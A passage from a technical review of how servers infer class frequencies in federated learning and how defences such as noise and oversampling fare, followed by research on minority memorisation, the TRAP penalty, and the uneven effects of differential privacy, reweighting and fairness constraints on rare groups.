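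The amount of auxiliary data matters more for some methods than for others. On facial expressions, where guessing would be right about 14% of the time, Zhou and colleagues identified the most common class with 67.5% accuracy using 20 examples per class and 86% using 150. Decaf's accuracy hardly changed between 2 and 30 examples per class.

The auxiliary examples must also resemble the private ones. Ramakrishna and Dán expect their estimates to get worse the more the two differ, because the server uses the model's behaviour on the auxiliary examples as a substitute for its behaviour on the private ones. Nakarmi and colleagues tested this by replacing real auxiliary data with an artificial graph. For random mixtures of classes in a network of medical papers, the summed error rose from 0.09 to 0.29, which was still about half that of random guessing. For a network of computer products, it rose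 from 0.23 to 0.71.

A server that coordinates training on ordinary photographs can easily find suitable auxiliary examples. For rare medical conditions or a company's internal records, the assumption that the server has such examples may be the hardest to meet. The experiments mostly take the private and auxiliary examples from the same dataset, so they probably overstate how well the methods would work in these settings.

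### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server calculate the sum of the participants' updates without seeing any individual update. For example, pairs of participants can agree on random numbers that one adds to its update and the other subtracts. These numbers hide the individual updates but cancel out in the sum.

This prevents us from directly applying methods that examine one participant at a time. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't work on encrypted updates, but add that cryptography requires more computation and communication, which may exclude participants with weak devices or slow connections.

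Secure aggregation doesn't hide the class frequencies of the group. If the participants all start from the same untrained model and take one step, their bias gradients add up to

*N*/*C* − *N_c*

where *N* is the number of examples they have between them and *N_c* the number in class *c*. The sum reveals the combined class counts just as precisely as a single update reveals one participant's. What the protocol conceals is which participant has which examples.

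Wang and colleagues designed their method for this situation. In most of their tests, 10 of 100 participants took part in each round. The method estimated how many of those 10 had a particular class, and was right to within one participant 91% to 100% of the time. Each participant had three to five of the ten classes as main classes, so always guessing four would be right to within one about two-thirds of the time. The method did better than that, so it clearly extracted information from the combined model.

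Their result for whether a class appeared at all is much weaker evidence. The success rate was 92% to 99%, but always answering "present" would have done at least as well, because a given class would be missing from the main classes of all ten participants in fewer than one round in a hundred.

Counting participants is also different from counting examples, since a hospital with one case of a disease and a hospital with a thousand each count as one participant. Wang and colleagues only sorted classes into groups with similar numbers of examples, and report that the sorting was entirely correct in 90% to 100% of training runs. This accuracy is surprising because two of the groups differed by only a quarter in size, while their preliminary test had found an obvious signal only at a fourfold difference.

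### Correcting imbalance

The same estimates can help a server train a better model. If the server knows that a class is rare across all participants, it can give that class more weight in the loss, as Wang and colleagues did in their 2021 paper on class imbalance. This requires only estimates for the whole group, so in principle it is compatible with secure aggregation.

Selecting participants by their class balance requires an estimate for each participant. Ramakrishna and Dán describe earlier methods that group participants so that their combined data are balanced, but in those methods the server already knows the class frequencies. In their own experiment, which used census records to predict whether someone earned over $50,000, they estimated the frequencies from updates and left out participants with very uneven data. The resulting model ranked high earners above low earners more reliably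 than a model trained with all participants, and it improved in fewer rounds.

The experiment is small, with a validation set of only 100 records. Leaving out participants with uneven data could also harm the shared model when most examples of a rare class are held by a few participants. A specialist clinic might have most of the examples of a disease and almost nothing else. Excluding it would make the remaining participants look more balanced but remove the data most useful to the shared model.

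Ramakrishna and Dán tested the published code for the estimator from the 2021 paper on individual participants. It returned nearly equal class shares whatever the true frequencies were, so a server that relied on it would not detect the imbalance it was meant to correct.

### Oversampling and noise

A participant can hide its class frequencies by balancing its data before training. Random oversampling repeats examples of the rarer classes until all classes are equally common. In Ramakrishna and Dán's test on census data, one of the two classes made up at most 20% of each participant's original data. After oversampling, every estimator returned 50% for both classes.

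The estimators had correctly measured the data that the participants trained on, which no longer had the original frequencies. But repeating fifty pictures a hundred times doesn't teach a model what other pictures of the class look like. The model may still be highly sensitive to new examples of that class, so a method that measures sensitivity or accuracy on new data might detect the original imbalance. Ramakrishna and Dán tested only estimators that use changes in the last layer, and only with two classes.

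Differential privacy is a less natural defence, because it limits the influence of individual records, while class frequency is a property of the whole dataset. It allows one record to change the probability of an output by a factor of at most *e* to the power ε, but for 100 records the bound grows to *e* to the power 100ε, which is hardly a limit. The added noise can still obscure class frequencies, but the formal guarantee is little help in judging how well.

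Zhou and colleagues measured both the protection and its drawback. They also tested dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. Random guessing would identify the most common class 10% of the time.

| Protection | MNIST: class identified | MNIST: model accuracy | CIFAR-10: class identified | CIFAR-10: model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 90% | 97% | 80% |
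| Dropout | 85% | 87% | 96% | 62% |
| Noise, ε = 96.9 | 86% | 84% | 85% | 75% |
| Noise, ε = 19.4 | 75% | 81% | 79% | 64% |
| Noise, ε = 4.85 | 24% | 32% | 73% | 62% |
| Noise, ε = 1.21 | 10% | 17% | 57% | 55% |

On MNIST, the noise that hid the most common class also made the model useless. On CIFAR-10, the strongest noise reduced accuracy by 25 percentage points, and the inference was still right more than half the time. The exact size of these losses is doubtful, because MNIST is by far the easier task, yet its model lost much more accuracy under the same noise. This suggests that Zhou and colleagues hadn't tuned the private training well. The averages also don't show which classes lost accuracy, and differential privacy often reduces accuracy most for minority classes.

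Noise is more effective against Decaf, because it disturbs the signs that identify absent classes. Dai and colleagues found that even their weakest noise (ε = 355) prevented accurate estimates for participants with absent classes, but it also reduced the shared model's accuracy from 98.8% to 93.1%. The simulation method is harder to stop with noise. When Ma and colleagues reduced ε from 40 to 5, the summed error rose only from 0.13 to 0.15, and the participant's model was still 86% accurate. At an ε of 1, the error rose to 0.26 and the accuracy fell to 50%. Their server could also add matching noise to its simulated participants, which assumes that the server knows how much noise the real ones use.

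Even the weakest noise that Shi and colleagues tested removed the useful information about class frequencies, judged against a guess that all classes are equally common. The classes were nearly equal in size, so that guess would give a divergence from the true frequencies of roughly 0.04. The weakest noise raised the divergence of the estimates from 0.03 to 0.07 and lowered the accuracy of the participants' models by about ten percentage points. The results look similar to the previous ones only when compared with random guesses, which had a divergence of about 0.4. The strongest noise raised the divergence only to 0.10, while accuracy fell from 59% to 21%.

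## Whether minority memorisation can be reduced, and who pays

Noise strong enough to hide class frequencies usually makes a model less accurate. Preventing memorisation may also reduce accuracy, and the long-tail theorem implies that rare groups would lose the most. But if some memorisation is only a by-product of the training method, developers could remove it without making the model worse for anyone.

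### A minority that can only be memorised

In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models with 70 million and 160 million weights on 2,000 synthetic job applications. In most examples, the model had to extract details such as an email address. In the rest, between 1% and 10%, it had to give the applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the text. The model could learn these minority answers only by memorising them, because one applicant's number gives no clue to another's. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on the minority examples alone.

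When the minority made up 1% of the data, or 20 examples, models trained on the mixture memorised the numbers far more than models trained on those 20 examples alone. The researchers measured memorisation by dividing the probability a model gave to the correct number by the probability given by a similar model that hadn't trained on it. Compared with training on the minority alone, the mixture raised this ratio 66-fold for the smaller model and 15-fold for the larger one. When the minority made up 5% or 10% of the data, the mixture made little difference.

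The difference at 1% comes from when training stopped. Every run used early stopping, which keeps the version of the model with the lowest loss on held-out validation data. Models trained on the minority alone reached their lowest validation loss after one epoch, because they had nothing to learn that applied to new applicants. In the mixture, the model kept improving on the extraction task for about ten epochs, and each epoch gave it another pass over the 20 numbers. The majority dominated the validation loss, so the problem didn't show up there.

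The size of the effect is uncertain. In three runs of the smaller model, the ratio was 99, 2,459 and 8,671. The highest value came from a run that stopped at epoch 8, while another run lasted until epoch 19, so the number of epochs isn't the only influence.

A related experiment supports the explanation, although it used only one run per condition. The researchers added 20 medical cases, each linking a patient identifier to a diagnosis, to 2,000 job applications. The ratio was 4,417 when the model trained on the mixture for 24 epochs, and 5.1 when it trained on the medical cases alone. When the majority was the unlearnable task instead, training stopped after three or four epochs and the ratio stayed around 1. The effect also disappeared in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, which learned the majority task within an epoch or two.

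Rarity alone didn't cause memorisation. When a simple rule connected the answer to details in the application, a 1% minority stayed near chance on the memorisation tests. Memorisation returned when the rules were too hard for the model to learn. The minority here is a type of question rather than a class label, but a classifier with a rare class could have the same problem if its developers use overall validation loss to decide when to stop training.

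### Shorter training and smaller steps

Early stopping still prevents a lot of memorisation. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained 35 configurations on the job applications, once to the lowest validation loss and once for a fixed, longer time. The average probability ratio for the secret answers was 2.6 with early stopping and 111.6 without it, and longer training increased the ratio in 32 of the 35 configurations.

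A lower learning rate also reduced memorisation, even among models with the same training loss. In the medical mixture, a model with a low learning rate trained for 129 epochs and stayed near chance, while the ordinary rate produced the ratio of 4,417 in 24 epochs. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues don't know why lower rates have this effect. Lower rates also gave a lower loss on new data, so the extra memorisation at higher rates brought no benefit on average. This is good evidence that part of what models memorise depends on the training settings.

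### Penalising what another model could not predict

Early stopping and lower learning rates affect everything the model learns. To target memorisation more precisely, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues split the data into two halves and train a reference model on one of them. They then train the model they intend to release on the other half. For each token, they calculate

advantage = ln(probability from the model) − ln(probability from the reference)

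If both models have learned a general pattern, both give the correct token a high probability and the advantage is near zero. If the model gives a secret token a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.01, the advantage is ln(0.5/0.01), or about 3.9. When both models train in the same way, the average advantage over all the trained tokens equals, in expectation, the generalisation gap measured in loss rather than accuracy. Feldman's memorisation score is related to the gap in accuracy in the same way.

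The penalty, called TRAP, adds a term to the ordinary loss for each token:

loss = −ln(probability from the model) + *w* × max(0, advantage − *h*)

Here *w* is the strength of the penalty and *h* is a threshold, usually zero. The penalty leaves the token's gradient unchanged below the threshold and multiplies it by 1 − *w* above it. Setting *w* to 1 therefore stops the model from learning the token any further, and setting it to 2 pushes the token's probability back down. The method doesn't require labels for sensitive tokens or minority examples.

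The table compares the penalty with other methods on the mixture with 1% favourite numbers and on student essays that contain names, addresses and phone numbers. The first row has no protection beyond early stopping, and each of the other rows shows a setting that removed much of the memorisation. Detectability is twice the distance of the AUC from 0.5, so 0 means chance and 1 means perfect detection. The table gives the highest value from four membership tests.

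| Method | Mixture: loss on new data | Mixture: detectability | Essays: loss on new data | Essays: detectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping only | 0.012 | Near 1 | 3.5 | 0.71 |
| Low-rank adapter (LoRA) | 0.0098 | 0.17 | 3.36 | 0.21 |
| Penalty | 0.0149 | 0.08 | 3.52 | 0.16 |
| Penalty with LoRA | 0.0084 | 0.14 | 3.37 | 0.17 |
| Differential privacy | 0.0497 (ε = 64) | 0.14 | 3.73 (ε = 8) | 0.17 |

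The mixture results are for the model with 160 million weights and the essay results for the one with 70 million. With only 20 secrets, chance alone can produce a detectability of up to about 0.27, so the last four methods can't be ranked by their protection on the mixture.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that their penalty offers a better trade-off than the alternatives in all their tests. The table supports this conclusion for differential privacy, which quadrupled the loss on the mixture even at an ε too large to guarantee much privacy. The support is weaker for LoRA, which when used alone had a lower loss than the penalty on both datasets. On medical case reports, the penalty did somewhat better than LoRA, with a loss of 2.92 against 3.11 at the same detectability of 0.24. The unprotected model's loss was 2.28. Weight decay and dropout hardly reduced memorisation of the favourite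 numbers.

The penalty also leaves the released model with only half of the data to train on, a drawback that these comparisons partly hide. A minority class of 50 examples would have about 25 left. On the mixture, training a larger LoRA adapter on both halves instead of one reduced its loss from 0.0070 to 0.0048. The protection has been shown only in experiments, not proven, and those experiments didn't include an attacker who adapts to it.

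### How clipping and noise weaken a rare class

Differential privacy gives a formal guarantee, but its usual implementation, DP-SGD, clips gradients and adds noise, which tends to reduce accuracy on rare classes. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) studied this effect on handwritten digits by cutting the digit 8 to 500 training images and leaving about 6,000 of each other digit. A batch of 256 images then contains about 28 of each common digit and two or three 8s.

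Early in ordinary training, the average gradient had a length of about 12 for the rare digit and less than 3 for the common ones. The table uses these lengths to illustrate what happens when DP-SGD clips each gradient to a maximum length of 1 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.8. It assumes that all gradients within a class point in the same direction.

| | One common digit | The rare digit |
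|---|---|---|
| Images in the batch | 28 | 2.3 |
| Length of each gradient | 3 | 12 |
| Combined length before clipping | 84 | 28 |
| Combined length after clipping | 28 | 2.3 |
| Combined length after clipping ÷ noise | 35 | 2.9 |

Before clipping, the rare class contributes a third as much to the weight update as a common class, because its larger gradients partly make up for its having fewer examples. Clipping removes this compensation, so the rare class then contributes only a twelfth as much. The noise is the same in every direction, so it obscures the rare class's weaker signal more.

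In the experiment, accuracy on the rare digit was 97% with ordinary training and 93% with either clipping or noise alone. Using both lowered it to 77%, while accuracy on the digit 2 fell only from 99% to 98%. Training for longer didn't close the gap. The rare class's average gradient was still about 110 after 60 epochs, compared with 11 for the common classes. Private training can therefore leave a model highly sensitive to a class it has learned poorly.

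Clipping and noise seem to have caused this loss of accuracy by keeping the model from learning what the 8s had in common. The loss isn't good evidence that the model needed to memorise the 8s, since Feldman and Zhang found little useful memorisation in MNIST. The formal guarantee didn't cause the loss, because an ε of 6.23 allows a single example to change a probability by a factor of about 500, which permits almost complete memorisation.

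### Which groups lose accuracy

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar losses of accuracy for darker-skinned faces, tweets in African-American English and rare groups of animals. Reptiles were relatively rare in the animal photographs, but both the private and the ordinary model recognised them well, so group size wasn't the only influence. In a test of age classification from faces, the groups with the lowest accuracy under ordinary training tended to lose the most under private training.

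*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) confirms that the loss can be severe. It reports that private training lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points on well-represented classes and by 68 points on an underrepresented one. But on two datasets about people, Adult and Dutch, the minority group didn't always lose more accuracy than the majority. The paper suggests that the outcome also depends on the model, the privacy method and the complexity of each group's data.

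The groups that lose accuracy may also get less privacy. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) calculated a separate ε for each training example. This is possible because the same noise hides a short gradient better than a long one. On CIFAR-10, cats had the lowest accuracy, and their average ε was 44% higher than that of automobiles, which had the highest accuracy. Both classes have 5,000 training images, so class size can't explain the difference. Everyone still has the overall guarantee, but people whose examples are easy to learn get extra protection.

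*SoK: Taming the Triangle* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023) describes research in which PATE produced less unequal accuracy losses than DP-SGD at similar levels of privacy. In PATE, separate models train on different parts of the private data and then vote, with added noise, on the labels for a final model.

### Private training on medical images

The most encouraging results come from Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*. They trained a network to detect eight conditions in 193,311 chest X-rays. The average AUC, which is the probability that the model scores an image with the condition higher than one without it, was 89.7% with ordinary training, 87.4% with an ε of 7.89 and 83.1% with an ε of 0.29.

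The loss for each condition was unrelated to its number of examples, with a correlation of 0.06. Conditions that were harder to diagnose under ordinary training tended to lose more. Patients under 30 made up less than 3% of the training images, but their advantage in accuracy grew from 4 percentage points to 7 at the strictest setting. The researchers think young patients' X-rays are easier to read because the patients have fewer other illnesses and can cooperate better during imaging.

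This is good evidence that protecting privacy doesn't always disadvantage a small group, but weaker evidence about rare classes. With only eight conditions, a measured correlation of 0.06 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.7 and 0.7. Even the least common condition appeared in 6.5% of the test images, which suggests around 10,000 training examples, whereas Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's rare digit made up less than 1% of a much smaller dataset.

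The network had already trained on another 210,652 chest X-rays without privacy protection. This pretraining mainly benefited underrepresented groups when private training followed, presumably because the network had less to learn from their noisy gradients. The privacy guarantee applied to each image rather than each patient, and patients had about four images on average, so their protection was weaker than the protection ε gives a single image.

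Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also trained a model, without pretraining, to detect pancreatic cancer using 1,625 CT scans. At an ε of 8, the loss of diagnostic accuracy wasn't statistically significant. At an ε of 0.29, accuracy was 9.5 percentage points lower for the second-oldest quarter of patients than for the others, compared with 0.3 points lower under ordinary training. The age groups were about equal in size, so group size can't explain the difference.

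*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* found much worse results for some minorities. It applied private training to datasets of between 1,000 and about 30,000 records about people, such as loan applications and criminal justice data. Accuracy remained acceptable for some groups but fell to roughly the level of random guessing for others, often underrepresented ones. Large datasets and suitable pretraining may explain much of the difference from the X-ray results, although no experiment has varied the two separately.

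### Giving rare examples more weight

Developers often try to help a rare class by giving its examples more weight in the loss. In simulations, Li and colleagues found that this can equalise the residual errors of two classes. But the extra weight also multiplies each rare example's gradient, which could make the model depend more on that example.

*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* describes two opposing effects of giving a group's examples more weight. If an example has weight *w* in a dataset of *n*, the formula for its influence on the model starts with *w*/*n* instead of 1/*n*. But if the extra weight helps the model classify the group confidently, the group's examples have smaller gradients and therefore less influence.

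The weights also change the curvature of the loss, which can cancel their direct effect. Suppose 100 of 10,000 examples belong to a minority, and each minority example has a weight of 10. If the minority is statistically identical to the majority, the weighting raises the factor that scales each minority example's influence from about 1/10,000 to 1/1,000. If the model treats the minority separately, only minority examples determine the curvature that affects them, so the weights raise both the gradient and the curvature tenfold and the factor stays at 1/100. Reweighting therefore adds least to the influence of the groups that are already most exposed.

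This calculation applies to a model that has finished training. Before then, higher weights help the model fit the minority sooner, and an under-learned example becomes memorised when the model fits it. Oversampling has a similar effect because the model sees each repeated example several times per epoch. The favourite numbers show how much extra passes can matter, and exact copies also increased exposure in Hughes and colleagues' experiment.

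Oversampling also weakens differential privacy, because the limit on one record's influence is much looser for a record that appears 12 times. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore consider oversampling and extra weights incompatible with standard DP-SGD. Weights can work if gradients are clipped after weighting, but a higher weight doesn't help a gradient that already exceeds the maximum length. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used weights based on class frequency when training privately on X-rays.

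### Fairness constraints

Instead of choosing weights in advance, developers can require a model to have similar error rates for different groups. Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested one such requirement, equalised odds, which compares people with the same correct label. A loan model would have to misclassify reliable borrowers equally often in each group, and the same would apply to unreliable borrowers.

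Their synthetic dataset had 2,500 records, half of them used for training. The most disadvantaged subgroup, minority-group members with a negative label, made up 2% of the dataset, or about 25 training records. They compared a constraint applied during training with post-processing, which adjusts the model's predictions without changing the model. The last column gives the accuracy for majority-group members with a negative label.

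| Model | Subgroup: accuracy on training data | Subgroup: accuracy on new data | Subgroup: membership inference correct | Majority group: accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 52.2% | 39.1% | 63.9% | 84.7% |
| Constraint during training | 80.1% | 49.2% | 68.8% | 79.2% |
| Post-processing | 48.4% | 41.0% | 55.0% | 47.9% |

Imposing the constraint during training raised the subgroup's accuracy by about 10 percentage points on new data but by 28 points on the training data, so the subgroup's generalisation gap grew from 13 points to 31. Most of the improvement on the training data was therefore memorisation. Post-processing reduced the privacy risk but achieved equality mainly by making the model much worse for the majority group.

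The privacy figures are too high because Chang and Shokri chose the loss threshold that best separated each subgroup's members from its non-members. With 25 of each, the best threshold would be right about 58% of the time by chance. Kulynych and colleagues identified this bias. It doesn't explain the increase, because in another set of runs, a single threshold for all the records, which chance affects much less, was right for 52.9% of the subgroup without the constraint and 60.8% with it.

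On law school records, the constraint barely helped the subgroup with the lowest accuracy, white students with the unfavourable outcome. Their accuracy on new data rose from 10.8% to 11.8%, while membership inference success rose from 71% to 82%. For non-white students with the same outcome, accuracy fell from 28.6% to 23.3%, and membership inference still became slightly more successful. The constraint equalised error rates on the training data, but the model learned little that applied to new students.

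*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* tests five fairness methods and finds that they don't uniformly increase privacy risk. In some cases, the kind of constraint Chang and Shokri used reduced the risk for particular subgroups. The paper attributes the differences to the type of model, the size of the subgroup and the fairness method. Many of its models also had limited complexity or used early stopping. Chang and Shokri likewise found little added privacy risk with shallow decision trees, which couldn't fit the disadvantaged subgroup even in the training data. A fairness constraint is therefore most likely to increase memorisation when a model can meet it by fitting a few difficult records individually.

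### Secrets and useful rare examples

Models can forget the favourite numbers without becoming less accurate on new applicants, which is consistent with the long-tail theorem. In the theorem, the benefit of memorising a singleton depends on the chance that a new example will come from the same subpopulation. No new applicant's number depends on an old one's, so this benefit is zero and forgetting the numbers should not reduce accuracy. The experiment also shows that models can memorise useless details very strongly under ordinary training, and that the training recipe influences how strongly.

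Unlike a secret, a memorised photograph of a rare bird may help the model recognise the next bird of that species. The penalty designed by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues can't distinguish the two. If the only example of a species is in the released model's half of the data, the reference model hasn't been trained on that species, so the released model's advantage over it can be as large for the photograph as for a favourite number. If the species has two examples, there is about an even chance that each half contains one. The reference can then learn the species too, and the penalty is unlikely to affect what the released model learns about it.

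The experiments don't show how much accuracy such groups would lose, because they measure the average loss on new data. When Feldman and Zhang removed influential memorised images from CIFAR-100, accuracy on the test images that depended on them fell by about 27 percentage points. If the same happened to groups that made up 2% of new data, overall accuracy would fall by only about half a point. To find out whether a method removes only useless memorisation, researchers would need to measure its effect on rare groups separately, using groups whose members help the model recognise one another.
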